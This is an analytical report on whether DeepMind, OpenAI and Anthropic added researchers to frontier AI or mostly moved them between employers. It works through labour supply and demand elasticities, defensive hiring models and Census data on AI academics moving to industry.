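# Did safety-motivated AI labs add researchers to frontier AI, or only move them between employers?

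## What would it mean for a frontier researcher to be replaceable?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most capable AI models. Their founders said that advanced AI might be very dangerous, then hired some of the field's best researchers to build it. Critics argue that this hiring sped up the technology the founders feared. A common reply is that the same researchers would have built it for somebody else. Who is right depends partly on whether the three labs brought new people into the work or hired people who would have done it anyway.

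Suppose someone finishes a PhD on neural networks in December 2015 and joins OpenAI, which is a few days old. She could instead have stayed in a university, as a postdoctoral researcher and perhaps later a professor. She could also have joined Google Brain or FAIR, the research groups inside Google and Facebook, or moved to London to work for DeepMind, which Google owns.

Suppose OpenAI hires a researcher to work on frontier AI, which means training models at or near the most capable level of the time. According to the net addition hypothesis, she would otherwise have become a professor and worked on something smaller or more theoretical, so frontier AI gains a researcher's worth of work that it would not have had without OpenAI. According to the reshuffling hypothesis, she would have gone to Google Brain and trained much the same models there, so OpenAI changed only who employed her.

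The labs have recruited many people, probably adding some to frontier AI and only moving others between employers. One can estimate the fraction added from how researchers and employers respond to pay.

### The five employers

Google Brain grew out of a project that began at Google in 2011. Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, co-founded it, according to The Next Web. Its researchers studied deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and developed it for use in Google's products.

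DeepMind, a year older than Google Brain, began as an independent company in London. Its aim was general AI, which many people then thought of as science fiction, as its co-founder Demis Hassabis recalled in the merger announcement from Google DeepMind (2023). Google bought the company four years after its founding for a reported £400 million. It then owned two frontier labs for nine years, until it merged them as Google DeepMind in April 2023. A researcher who moved from Brain to DeepMind in 2016 was therefore moving between two labs with the same owner.

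FAIR (Facebook AI Research, later Fundamental AI Research) began in 2013, when the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun joined Facebook to run it. Five years later, Facebook said the group aimed to understand intelligence and "to make machines significantly more intelligent". By then it had labs in eight cities. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg put FAIR into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained. That October the company planned about 600 job cuts in AI, and Fortune (2025) listed FAIR among the teams affected. A month later LeCun told colleagues that he would leave at the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025).

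OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit with nine founding staff. Its stated purpose was to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Funders had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the non-profit that could raise investment and pay capped returns. In October 2025 that company became a public benefit corporation, a business with a public purpose written into its charter.

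Anthropic did not exist when the 2015 graduate was looking for work. Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues and started Anthropic in 2021, also as a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to study the safety of advanced AI systems by building them. The graduate could join Anthropic only by changing jobs later, which is one reason to treat its hiring separately from OpenAI's.

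### What counts as a safety-motivated lab

This report uses "safety-motivated lab" to mean a frontier lab whose founders gave concern about the dangers of advanced AI as a main reason for starting it. The definition depends on what the founders said, not on how responsibly the lab behaves or how good its safety researchers are.

Anthropic most clearly qualifies as safety-motivated, since its founders have said they started it because AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did and they were not confident that this would go well. The evidence for DeepMind comes mainly from its founders as individuals. Shane Legg, who started the company with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, said in a 2011 interview that he ranked AI as the number one risk of the century.

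OpenAI's founding announcement is less about safety than its reputation suggests. It has one sentence on how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", and the rest is mostly about openness and broad benefit. The wording also varies between copies. The text on OpenAI's own site describes AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", while the copy that Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted on launch day has "as is possible safely". OpenAI's later *Mission* page, undated but from when the staff numbered 60, is clearer and gives the aim as building "safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities).

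Some people dispute the label "safety-motivated", and they have a case. Founders have mixed motives. In May 2015 Sam Altman, soon to be OpenAI's co-chair, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop AI, and that if it was coming anyway it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. His motive was probably part worry about safety and part ordinary rivalry. Other critics point to what happened later. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in 2024 and said publicly that safety had come second to products.

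These objections affect whether the founders deserve credit for their motives more than they affect the labour question. For that question, the label only identifies people who might have stayed out of AI because they feared it. It makes sense to ask what would have been different if they had, whereas few people expected Google or Facebook to stay out for that reason.

### Three questions about one graduate

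When people call a researcher replaceable, they mean that someone else would have made good her absence at little loss. The claim sounds simple, but it tends to run together three questions:

- Would this person have done frontier work anyway?
- Would someone else have filled the place?
- Would the whole field have had as many researchers without the lab?

All three are about what would have happened if a person had not joined a lab or if the lab had not existed. The answers can differ, as a few versions of the graduate's story show.

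Suppose that without OpenAI she would have gone to Google Brain. She would have done frontier work either way, but her choice of OpenAI leaves a post open at Google Brain. If Google Brain fills it with another new PhD who would otherwise have become a professor, that person is the researcher OpenAI's existence added to frontier AI. Hiring someone to fill a gap like this is called backfilling, and it can run through several employers. Google Brain might recruit from FAIR, and FAIR from DeepMind. The chain ends when an employer either hires someone from outside frontier work, which makes a net addition, or leaves the post empty, which makes a reshuffle.

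Now suppose that she would have become a professor, but that OpenAI had a second candidate who was nearly as good and also bound for a university. If she had turned the job down, OpenAI would have hired him, so her decision to accept added almost nothing to the size of the field. OpenAI's decision to open the post did add someone, because one of the two would take it instead of a university job. The fact that OpenAI could have replaced her therefore doesn't show that the lab made no difference.

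The total number of frontier researchers could also stay the same even when she looks like a clear addition. In this case, she would otherwise have become a professor, and nobody else could have done her job. But OpenAI's arrival raises researchers' salaries, so Google Brain hires one fewer person than it had planned. That person takes a job outside frontier AI, which offsets her entry into the field.

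So a lab may have added researchers to frontier AI even if interviews with its staff show that most of them would otherwise have worked at Google. We also can't assume that it added as many researchers as it has former academics on its payroll.

The earlier labs also contributed to the founding of the later ones. In his email, Altman gave Google's lead as a reason for starting OpenAI, and Google's lead in 2015 owed a lot to DeepMind. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. The number of researchers DeepMind added therefore depends on whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have existed without it. If they wouldn't have, the number includes some researchers who never worked at DeepMind.

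Headcount also leaves out quality. If the graduate's replacement is half as productive, the field has the same number of researchers but does less research. Headcount therefore doesn't measure how much a few very good people change the pace of the work.

### Why a university is not just another employer

The two hypotheses differ only if researchers would have done different work at a university. In 2012 they might not have, because universities also did frontier research. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, the image recognition system that started the deep learning boom, at the University of Toronto, and they trained it on two consumer graphics cards.

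Computing power changed most. In July 2017 Sutskever, by then OpenAI's research director, wrote in an email to Musk and Greg Brockman that until very recently nobody could make a single experiment run faster by using many graphics processors together, so universities had in effect had as much computing power as companies. He said this had just changed, and put Google Brain's stock at around 100,000 processors and FAIR's at 15,000 to 20,000. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) reports that large datasets, specialised hardware and cloud computing now carry fixed costs that few universities can meet.

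For the graduate, the answer therefore depends on the date. A university post in 2015 might have kept her close to the frontier for another year or two, but by 2020 such a post would have left her well outside it unless she could use a company's computers.

Team size supports the same conclusion. The AlexNet paper had three authors. The 2016 paper on AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had 20, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3 had 31. A professor with a handful of students, who each need their own thesis, would struggle to put that many people on one system.

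In 2015, a young scientist could join OpenAI or FAIR and keep building a public reputation. OpenAI promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and FAIR made a point of releasing papers and code early and often. That openness removed one of the usual reasons for staying in a university.

The last of the four, freedom to choose topics, is the hardest to assess. A professor picks her own problems, within what grants will pay for, while a company can redirect its researchers at short notice. However, FAIR's managers were asking for work on reasoning, prediction and unsupervised learning, which an academic might have picked anyway. The company mostly gave a researcher bigger machines if she would have chosen the same topic at a university, but it also changed what she worked on if she would have chosen something far from large models.

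### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody can rerun 2015 without OpenAI. The available evidence is of four kinds, and each bears on a different part of the problem.

Career records show where people worked and what they earned. The most detailed set for AI comes from Akcigit and colleagues, who linked published researchers to US Census Bureau employment data and could then follow 42,000 of them over two decades. Payroll data still cover researchers who move to companies, whereas publication lists can lose track of them because they tend to publish less after the move.

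The employment data cover only American jobs, so they leave out a job at DeepMind in London. "Industry" means any employer that is not a university, college or similar school, which puts OpenAI in the same category as a bank's fraud detection team. Some PhD stipends never reach the payroll data, so the matching can miss students who live on them. A student who has published a paper and earns a university salary as a research assistant counts as an academic. The transition rate is the share of university researchers who move to a job outside universities, so it counts her when she graduates and joins Google, just as it counts a professor who resigns to do the same. Reading the rate as a loss of faculty therefore requires looking at age as well. Some people also work in both sectors. LeCun has remained a professor at New York University, according to Fortune (2025), but the Census method would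 class him by whichever steady job paid him more.

Career records show only what people did. If researchers were already leaving universities in growing numbers before a lab opened, it is more plausible that the lab's recruits would have joined another frontier AI employer without it, but we still can't tell where any one of them would have gone.

Some researchers had job offers from other employers when they chose a lab, and emails between OpenAI's founders mention several of these offers. An offer from FAIR, Facebook's AI lab, is good evidence that a researcher could have done frontier work without OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether FAIR then gave the job to someone else. Offers can also overstate the options a researcher would have had without OpenAI, since a company may make an offer partly to keep her from a rival, and might not have made one at all if the rival didn't exist.

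Testimony is the only direct evidence of motive. A researcher who says she would never have worked for an advertising company may well be right, but people who make such statements usually have a stake in them, and many make them years later. Founding announcements need the same care. The opening paragraphs of OpenAI's announcement end with the hope that its goal and structure will matter most "to the best in the field", so the announcement was recruiting researchers as well as stating beliefs.

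The best available evidence on whether top researchers are replaceable in the strict sense comes from natural experiments, events that remove scientists for reasons unrelated to how their research was going. Economists have studied the sudden deaths of leading scientists and the Nazi government's dismissal of professors. Because the losses were unrelated to the research, economists can compare the colleagues left behind with similar scientists who lost no one, and learn whether the work slowed down or others took it over. This evidence comes from university science, though, mostly in other fields and some of it from the 1930s. The scientists who died were also lost to research altogether, whereas a researcher who leaves Google Brain for OpenAI keeps working. The dismissals are somewhat closer to a change of employer, since many of the professors emigrated and continued their research abroad.

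## How can one work out how many researchers a new lab adds?

Counting where a lab's staff came from doesn't by itself show how many researchers the lab added to frontier AI. If OpenAI hires a researcher from Google, and Google replaces her with a new PhD who was bound for a university job, frontier AI gains a researcher, but a survey of OpenAI's staff would show only a move from Google. The survey would also count a professor who joined OpenAI as an addition, even if Google had been about to hire that professor anyway.

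Economists who evaluate public projects face the same problem when they work out where a project's workers come from. In *Introduction to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Harberger (2008) warns against simply asking the workers about their last jobs, because their old employers probably replaced them with people who left other jobs. "We are looking for the ultimate sources, not the immediate ones," he writes. He finds these by comparing how the labour market would develop with and without the project, which takes assumptions as well as data. In a Mexican study that he advised, covering about 40 local labour markets, the economists assumed that other employment in the same area would fall by half the number of workers a project hired.

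Mercan and Schoefer (2020) report in *Jobs and Matches* that employers class 56 per cent of their vacancies as replacements for someone who quit. In *New Jobs and Old Jobs*, they estimate that a workplace makes about 0.73 extra hires for each extra person who quits. Suppose AI labs refill posts at that rate and find half of the replacements outside frontier work. If OpenAI hired 100 people from other labs, each move would leave a vacancy, and filling it from another lab would open a vacancy there. About 57 of these chains would end with someone new entering the field, and 43 with an empty post. If only a tenth of the replacements came from outside, about 21 chains would end with a new entrant.

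But these rates describe ordinary turnover. When a new lab tries to hire a tenth of a small field at once, replacements become more expensive for every employer, and some decide not to replace the people they lose. A better method therefore has to account for pay.

### The net-addition formula

*Principles Underlying the Economic Analysis of Projects* (Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger, 2011) gives the standard result for a new buyer in any market, which depends on two elasticities. When pay rises by one per cent, the number of researchers available to the field rises by *e* per cent (the supply elasticity), and the number the other employers want falls by *d* per cent (the demand elasticity).

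Say that frontier AI has *N* researchers and that a new lab hires *H*. Its demand pushes up pay across the field by some fraction *g*. The higher pay brings in *e* × *g* × *N* people from outside, and it leads the other employers to do without *d* × *g* × *N* people whom they would otherwise have employed. Each of the lab's hires has to come from one of these two groups, so:

*H* = (*e* × *g* × *N*) + (*d* × *g* × *N*)

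Solving for the rise in pay gives:

*g* = *H* / [*N* × (*e* + *d*)]

The net addition is the number who came in from outside, *e* × *g* × *N*. Putting in the value of *g* gives:

Net addition = *H* × *e* / (*e* + *d*)

The net number of researchers added, as a share of the lab's hires, is therefore *e* / (*e* + *d*). This share doesn't depend on the size of the field, though the rise in pay does.

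Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, a new lab hires 100, and *d* is 1. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) estimates *e* at 0.14 for American inventors. With that value, pay rises by about 9 per cent, which brings about 12 people into the field and leaves other employers with 88 fewer. If *e* is 2 instead, pay rises by only about 3 per cent and the lab adds about 67 people.

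| Supply elasticity (*e*) | Demand elasticity (*d*) | Added to the field | Taken from other employers | Rise in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1 | 12 | 88 | 9% |
| 2 | 1 | 67 | 33 | 3% |
| 0.14 | 0.1 | 58 | 42 | 42% |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 17 | 83 | 42% |

Researchers "taken from other employers" include people those employers would otherwise have hired. In a growing field, for example, Google Brain might expand by 20 people rather than 30, without anyone resigning.

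The demand elasticity matters as much as the supply elasticity, although it gets less attention. Suppose Google and Facebook keep their research groups at full strength whatever it costs, so that *d* is only 0.1. They refill nearly every post that the new lab empties, and pay rises until enough people come in from outside. The lab now adds 58 people instead of 12, even though outsiders are no more willing to join than before. If *d* were zero, all 100 hires would be net additions. Someone who argues that the lab mostly moved researchers between employers therefore has to show both that researchers are scarce and that the other employers employed fewer of them when pay rose. A company that expects AI to decide its future might not cut back in this way.

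Salaries can't settle this. In the last two rows of the table pay rises by the same 42 per cent, but the lab adds 58 people in one case and 17 in the other. The rise in pay depends on the sum of the two elasticities, while the share added depends on their ratio. If AI salaries soared after OpenAI opened, that would suggest that both elasticities were low, but it wouldn't show how many people OpenAI added. (The 42 per cent is also rough, because the formula treats supply and demand as straight lines and works best for small changes.)

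### How responsive is the supply of researchers?

To estimate the supply elasticity, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used US patent applications from 1970 to 2019, covering more than seven million inventors in 132 technical fields. They gave each inventor one unit of labour a year and split it equally among the applications she filed that year, and then among each application's fields. They added up these shares to get the research labour in each field.

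They also needed a measure of what inventors stood to gain. Salaries leave out shares, promotions and future raises, so they estimated each patent's value from the change in the company's share price when the patent office announced it. They divided that value among the patent's inventors, and adjusted the average for each field by the proportion of applications that succeeded. Then they compared yearly changes in this payoff with yearly changes in the number of inventors, allowing for anything that affected all fields at once.

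Simply comparing the payoff per inventor with the number of inventors would probably make supply look less responsive than it is. If new visas bring more engineers into a field, for example, companies put more of them on each project, so the number of inventors rises while the payoff per inventor falls. To avoid this, the economists used only the changes in payoff that they could predict from the size of the patenting companies a year earlier and the value of patents before dividing it among inventors.

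They found that a 1 per cent rise in the payoff brought 0.14 per cent more inventors into a field. The figure was 0.17 for 1970 to 1995 and 0.07 for 1996 to 2019. If *d* is 1, the later figure implies that a lab hiring 100 people adds about seven. The economists suggest the figure fell because research has become more specialised, which makes changing fields slower and more expensive.

This is weaker support for reshuffling than it looks, because it concerns inventors who change patent fields, not professors who join AI labs. A chemist who wants to patent in computing has to learn a new subject, whereas a professor of machine learning who joins DeepMind already knows most of what she needs. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer science researchers and found that publishing at AI conferences predicted a move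 to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to academia. The firms were hiring people for skills they could show in academic work. The supply elasticity for moves from universities to frontier labs is therefore probably higher than 0.14.

The patent data also record such moves poorly. A professor who publishes papers but never applies for a patent isn't in the data. If she joins a company and files an application, she appears as a new inventor, even if her research is the same as before. The estimate includes some researchers who left universities, but groups them with every chemist who stayed in chemistry.

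Strictly, 0.14 is the elasticity with respect to the value of researchers' patents, not their pay. If a 1 per cent rise in patent value raises pay by only 0.5 per cent, the elasticity with respect to pay is 0.28, and the lab would add about 22 people out of 100. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues argue that pay follows patent value closely, because researchers often hold shares and bargain over the value they create, but their main support for this is a simulation of their own model.

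The average also combines very different estimates for individual fields, such as 2.27 for electronic circuitry and 0.016 for static stores, a class of computer memory. With *d* at 1, these estimates correspond to adding 69 people and two people, even though the fields are neighbouring parts of the same industry. Some of this spread is probably noise, since the estimates for a few fields were negative.

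They also tried wages directly, using government figures on employment and pay by occupation since 2001. The elasticity for research occupations was 2.57, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true value could be zero or above seven. They stress that the same method gave about 20 for other occupations, so research is much less responsive. That is fair, but an elasticity of 20 would mean that a 5 per cent raise doubles the workforce, which casts doubt on the method. The wage estimate is therefore too weak to establish a value near 2. The patent estimate doesn't rule one out either, because its evidence is too far removed from the AI labour market.

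### When the large firms hire defensively

The formula assumes that employers hire fewer people when pay rises. But a large company may sometimes want pay to rise, because it can afford higher salaries and its smaller rivals can't. Defensive hiring means hiring researchers partly to keep them from rivals or to make them more expensive for rivals to hire.

In the model of Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, an established company moves first and sets the going wage for researchers in its industry. Possible new firms then decide whether to enter. Each would hire one researcher and has its own chance of an invention that would displace the established company. A firm enters only if that chance, multiplied by the profit from success, covers the wage. When the wage goes up, the firms with the worst chances stay out, and the established company is less likely to be displaced.

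The established company has to weigh this against its wage bill, since it pays the higher wage to all its researchers. If it has a large research staff and modest profits, it does better by keeping pay down, as a dominant employer usually would. But if its staff is small and it has large profits to protect, it pays above the competitive wage and hires more people than their research alone would justify. The effect is strongest when the supply of researchers is inelastic, because if higher pay drew many people from other fields, the company would have to employ a great many of them to keep the wage high.

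Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues think this describes the top American technology companies well, because these companies have very high market values and employ a small share of all relevant researchers. It may describe them less well in frontier AI. In 2015 few people could do the work, and Google, which owned both Google Brain and DeepMind, employed a good part of them. If salaries had risen generally, Google would have had to pay all of those employees more.

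The paper's closest match to new labs entering such a market is a simulated subsidy that pays 10 per cent of new firms' research wages. The subsidy cuts the established companies' share of researchers from 48 to 42.1 per cent, but raises the share of all workers who do research only from 5.50 to 5.51 per cent. The new firms' research staff grows by about 0.33 per cent of the workforce, and only 0.01 percentage points of that is new to research. So about 3 per cent of their extra researchers are net additions, or perhaps 6 per cent allowing for rounding, and the established companies would have employed the rest.

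The simulation's result is more extreme than the formula's, but it covers all kinds of research outside universities, not just frontier AI. Someone who leaves a chemicals company for an AI lab counts as a researcher before and after the move, even though she is a net addition to frontier AI.

When the subsidy goes to the established companies instead, at the same total cost, the share of workers in research rises to 5.74 per cent. The pay premium for research jobs over production jobs rises from 12 to 18.6 per cent, which draws more people in. So the effect of a new lab depends partly on how its rivals respond. Suppose that when OpenAI opens, Google wants 20 more researchers at any given salary than it otherwise would. In the example with *e* at 0.14 and *d* at 1, the number of researchers added to the field then rises from about 12 to about 15, and some of those 15 work at Google.

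Adding researchers doesn't necessarily speed up progress. In the simulation, subsidising the established companies slightly lowers technological growth, from 1.30 to 1.28 per cent a year, even though more people do research. But the economists assumed that established companies are no better at research than the weakest possible entrant. That assumption seems a poor fit for Google, which already owned DeepMind when DeepMind built AlphaGo.

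*Where Have All the Creative Talents Gone*, by Akcigit and Goldschlag, presents a related model in which an established company outbids a new firm for an inventor and then leaves her idea unused. If this happens in AI, a new lab that hires such a researcher away from an established company adds to the work done, even if the total number of researchers stays the same.

Benkert, Letina and Liu (2025), in *Startup Acquisitions*, study hiring meant to keep people from an existing competitor, which they call talent hoarding. In their model, a company buys a startup for its staff, even though they are a poor fit, because a rival might otherwise get them and make better use of them. They point out that if a company can't use a technology, it can license it to a competitor, but it has no such way to pass on a researcher. They suggest the same motive could apply to ordinary recruitment of people with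 rare skills. If so, Google might have made the 2015 graduate a defensive offer even in a world without OpenAI, to keep her from Facebook.

### Motives other than pay, and later years

The formula treats the new lab as one more employer offering money. Harberger used to tell his classes about advertisements offering truck drivers $200 a day in northern Alaska, when the usual wage in Chicago was about $50. The advertisements ran for months, because the extra $150 was roughly what it took to make up for the dark and the cold. He guessed that drivers in Hawaii might work for $30. A lab whose purpose appeals to researchers is like the Hawaiian employer, and it may attract people who would not join Google for any ordinary salary.

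Suppose 20 of the lab's 100 hires came for its mission and would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI. The lab then competes for only 80 people from the existing pool, and with *e* at 0.14 and *d* at 1, hiring them draws about ten more people into frontier AI. The lab adds about 30 people in total, rather than 12. When supply responds weakly to pay, a small group drawn by the mission can account for most of the net addition.

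The number also depends on how long people have to respond. Higher salaries can't turn a biologist into a computer scientist within a year, but they can lead a biology undergraduate to apply for a PhD in computing. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues compared changes over ten years instead of one, they found an elasticity between 0.12 and 0.30, depending on the period. At 0.30, the lab eventually adds about 23 people. They also cite a survey of undergraduates in which a 1 per cent rise in an occupation's expected earnings made students 0.74 per cent more likely to choose it. That figure would put the number at about 43, but it is probably too high for frontier AI because it concerns broad occupations rather than narrow research fields.

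Some of these additional researchers would have joined frontier AI later anyway. A student who joins OpenAI in 2016 but would otherwise have joined Google Brain in 2018 is a net addition for two years.

Defensive hiring is also less attractive because it draws in future recruits. In the fuller version of the model, high pay this year brings more researchers into the industry next year. To keep the wage up, the established company has to employ them too, at more than their work is worth to it. The economists call this the dynamic attraction effect. When they removed these delayed moves from the simulation, the established companies' share of researchers rose from 48 to 52.4 per cent, because driving up pay was cheaper in the long run.

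Jenkins and colleagues expect new supply to meet more of any added demand over time, unless something needed to produce it is scarce. For AI researchers, the scarce input may be professors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three of the 12 people a lab adds are professors, and that each would have trained one future frontier researcher every two years. After eight years, 12 researchers would have gone untrained, which cancels the original gain. The loss would be smaller if the students found other supervisors. Universities also refill posts, but they may hire young researchers who would otherwise have gone to Google. In that case, the hiring chain leads back to frontier AI, and the lab has added one fewer researcher than it seemed to.

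## How many AI researchers were leaving universities anyway?

If the graduate of December 2015 had turned OpenAI down for a university post, she might not have stayed there long, because companies were hiring more and more young AI academics. The sooner she would have left for a lab like Google Brain, the less OpenAI added to frontier AI by hiring her. It also matters whether young academics like her were already leaving universities before the safety-motivated labs opened.

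### The outflow before and after 2010

The share of American AI researchers working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019, among those whom Akcigit and colleagues followed. The yearly rate at which researchers left universities more than doubled over the two decades of data, and by the end it was six times as high for researchers under 40 as for older ones.

| Share of university AI researchers leaving per year | Start of the data | 2010 | 2021 |
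|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Under 40 | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| 40 and over | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

About 70 per cent of those who left remained in industry over the next five years, so most of these moves weren't brief visits.

The safety-motivated labs can't have caused the rise up to 2010, because DeepMind, the oldest of them, opened only that year. They may not have added much to the later rise either. The overall rate reached 3.4 per cent in 2021, and it would have reached about 3.2 per cent if it had kept climbing at its earlier pace. For researchers under 40, the actual rate was 6.6 per cent, and the same projection gives 6.0. The rates imply that about 5,000 of the 12,000 AI researchers in American universities were under 40 by then, so the difference for this group is about 30 people a year.

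A straight line through two points is a weak forecast. The 2008 financial crisis had cut hiring sharply, so the 2010 rates were probably low. Without the crisis, the earlier climb would have been steeper and fewer than 30 people would be unexplained. On the other hand, the earlier climb was partly due to the growth of web companies and might have levelled off without deep learning, in which case more than 30 would be unexplained. The data also leave out moves to DeepMind in London. Still, these rates show little sign of a large American exodus that began with the new labs.

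Pay rose later than the outflow, and much faster. The annual earnings needed to be in the top 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry rose from about $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In universities the same threshold rose only from $301,000 to $392,000, so the gap grew fivefold, compared with 75 per cent for scientists of all kinds. The threshold for the top 10 per cent in industry more than doubled, to about $517,000, while in universities it hardly moved from $184,000. The industry figures are probably too low because they leave out unexercised stock options.

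Akcigit and colleagues date the surge in top pay to the early 2010s, around the time of AlexNet. Companies were therefore bidding up pay for the best researchers several years before OpenAI opened, so a strong graduate in 2015 would probably have had other offers.

### Did young researchers turn to older companies?

Akcigit and colleagues treat 2017 as a second turning point. They define incumbents as employers that are at least 20 years old and have at least 1,000 employees. After 2017, the yearly rate at which academics under 40 moved to incumbents rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent, while the rate of moves to other employers stayed at 2.6 per cent. They connect the change with the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Large, established companies had the data and computers to make the most of it.

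OpenAI counts among the other employers because it met neither the age nor the size requirement. It was two years old in 2017 and had only about 100 staff in early 2019. Facebook was large enough but was founded only in 2004, so FAIR is in the same group. The flat rate of 2.6 per cent is therefore no evidence that OpenAI's growth drew more people out of universities, but a modest effect could easily be missed. With about 5,000 academics under 40, that rate amounts to 130 moves a year, and ten extra moves to OpenAI would raise it by only 0.2 percentage points.

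Google's age makes the finding harder to interpret. The company started in September 1998, so it turned 20 in 2018, just as the two rates began to separate. Moving from Stanford to Google Brain counted as joining a young company before then and an incumbent soon afterwards, though the exact year of the switch depends on how the Census Bureau dates the company's birth. The incumbent rate would have jumped even if academics had kept making the same choices.

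How much this matters depends on how many people Google hired. Suppose it hired 0.6 per cent of young academics in 2017, or about one in nine of those who left. If Google had counted as an incumbent throughout, the rate of leaving for incumbents would have risen from 3.2 to 3.8 per cent, and the rate for everyone else from 2.0 to 2.6 per cent. Both rates would have risen by the same amount, so there would be no shift towards older companies.

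One in nine is a plausible figure. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) found 211 departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 22 were to Google or DeepMind, about one in ten. Younger people may have moved differently from professors, but Google could account for much of the apparent change. Akcigit and colleagues could test this by sorting companies by founding date instead of age, so that no company changes groups partway through.

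Young academics were leaving universities at a rate of about 5.2 per cent in 2017 and 6.6 per cent in 2021. Grouping Google differently based on its founding date doesn't change these totals.

### The odds for one young academic

If 6.6 per cent of those remaining left each year, 29 per cent of a group of young academics would leave within five years and 49 per cent within ten. The 2015 graduate would have started when the rate was lower. At the 2017 rate, the figures would be 23 per cent and 41 per cent.

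These figures are probably too high for the average person who had just chosen a university career. The transition rate includes students who go straight from a PhD to a company, and that person would already have passed that point. People also differ in how much they want to leave. Suppose half of young academics would never leave and the other half leave at a rate of 13.2 per cent a year. The overall rate in the first year is still 6.6 per cent, but only 38 per cent of the whole group have left after ten years, because the people who want to leave go early.

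Most researchers who left universities didn't join frontier labs, either. Miserocchi and colleagues looked at where people with PhDs worked three years after graduating. Between 2005 and 2020, the share in academia fell from 61 to 47 per cent, while the share at six large technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5 to 11 per cent. In 2020 these six firms employed only about a fifth of the graduates who worked outside academia. If the same fraction of people who left universities later went to these firms, a young academic had about a 6 per cent chance of moving to one of them within five years, and many researchers there didn't do frontier work.

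OpenAI tried to hire people whom other companies also wanted, and they were much more likely than the average young academic to leave universities. If it had chosen its staff at random from young academics, nearly all of them wouldn't otherwise have done frontier work.

### Who left, and for which companies

The best evidence on this comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 researchers who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, comparing those whose papers were accepted with rejected authors who had similar scores, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six large firms by 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. The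 effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, for whom acceptance also raised the chance of joining a conference sponsor within three years by 10 points.

When two students submit papers of about the same quality and only one is accepted, employers learn something about the students from the decision, but it probably doesn't change what either student wants from a career. The extra moves to large firms therefore came mostly from greater interest among recruiters. The accepted students may still have been better in ways the scores didn't reflect, although employers would have had to notice this too.

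The result supports both hypotheses. If many young researchers join a large firm when it asks them, OpenAI's recruits would probably have said yes to Google. But Google could also have replaced the people it lost to OpenAI by asking others, which would make the supply of researchers more responsive to demand and the net addition larger.

Acceptance made male students more likely to move to the large firms and female students more likely to take tenure-track jobs, which are university posts that can become permanent. It did not increase men's tenure-track jobs or women's moves to the large firms. A woman who joined a lab in 2018 was therefore somewhat more likely than a man with the same record to have had a university career as her alternative.

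Studies of publication records show a similar pattern in who left. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers who worked on deep learning, had many citations or came from elite universities were more likely to move to industry. Google, Microsoft and Facebook were prominent among their new employers. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain, Wirtz and Bianchini, 2025) used a different publication database and again found that young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions were the most likely to leave, mainly for the big technology firms.

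The 2015 graduate fits all of these descriptions. She was young, worked on neural networks, and had an offer from a lab that wanted the best people in the field. She could also expect a large raise. Akcigit and colleagues compared AI academics who left for industry with similar academics who moved between universities. Three years later, those who had left for industry earned 63 per cent more than would be expected from their earlier pay and the pay of the comparison group. For scientists in general, the premium was 23 per cent.

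No study has measured how often academics with offers from top labs left for industry. At 2017 rates, 42 per cent would have left within five years if they were twice as likely to leave in any year as the average young academic, and 57 per cent if they were three times as likely. A reasonable guess is that without OpenAI, about half of its early recruits from universities would have been in industry by 2020, and a larger share of those than usual would have gone to a frontier lab. The others might have stayed because they liked universities, or because they would have joined only a company with OpenAI's purpose.

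### Did higher pay bring people in?

The Census figures can also be used to check the supply elasticity, *e* in the net-addition formula. The number of AI researchers in American industry grew by 140 per cent, from about 7,500 in 2001–2010 to about 18,000 in 2011–2021. Mean pay rose by about 30 per cent, from $120,000 to $158,000 for men and from $88,000 to $113,000 for women. Dividing the growth in researchers by the growth in pay gives an elasticity of between four and five, roughly 30 times the estimate of 0.14 for American inventors. At that elasticity, if *d* is 1, a lab that hired 100 people would add more than 80.

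This is far too high, because the division would be right only if higher pay had caused all of the field's growth over 20 years. About 6,200 of the 10,500 extra researchers came from abroad, including 2,300 born in China and 1,200 born in India, so visas mattered as well as salaries. Students also had a new reason to choose AI once neural networks began to work well. The count probably drifts upwards as well. People enter it when they publish their first paper and apparently stay in it, so the total could rise even if the field stayed the same size.

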